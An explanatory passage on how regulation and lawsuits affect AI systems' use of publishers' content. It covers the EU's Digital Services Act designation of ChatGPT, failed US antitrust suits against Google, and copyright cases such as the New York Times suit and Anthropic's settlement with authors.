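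On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These risks include harm to media freedom and pluralism, so the audits could eventually cover how ChatGPT treats publishers. But the law doesn't require OpenAI to pay publishers or send them visitors.

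### American lawsuits

In the United States, publishers have mostly gone to court. Their antitrust argument, similar to the European one, is that Google uses its power in search to obtain articles for its AI answers, because no publisher can do without Google. The argument has failed so far. Abu-Fadel reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims by Chegg and by Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. Mehta also heard the government's case against Google, and in September 2025 he declined to make the company offer publishers an AI opt-out.

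Copyright cases have had more success, but they concern copying rather than lost visits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 a judge let its main copyright claims go ahead. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, after downloading pirated copies. The judge in that case had already ruled that training a model on books the company bought was lawful.

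Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts. An assistant that reproduces three paragraphs of a historian's article may infringe the historian's copyright, but one that reads the article and reports in its own words that Sweden lost Livonia in 1721 probably doesn't, even if nobody opens the article again. Copyright is therefore likely to help novelists and newspapers with distinctive writing more than encyclopedias, documentation and other sites that people visit mainly for facts.
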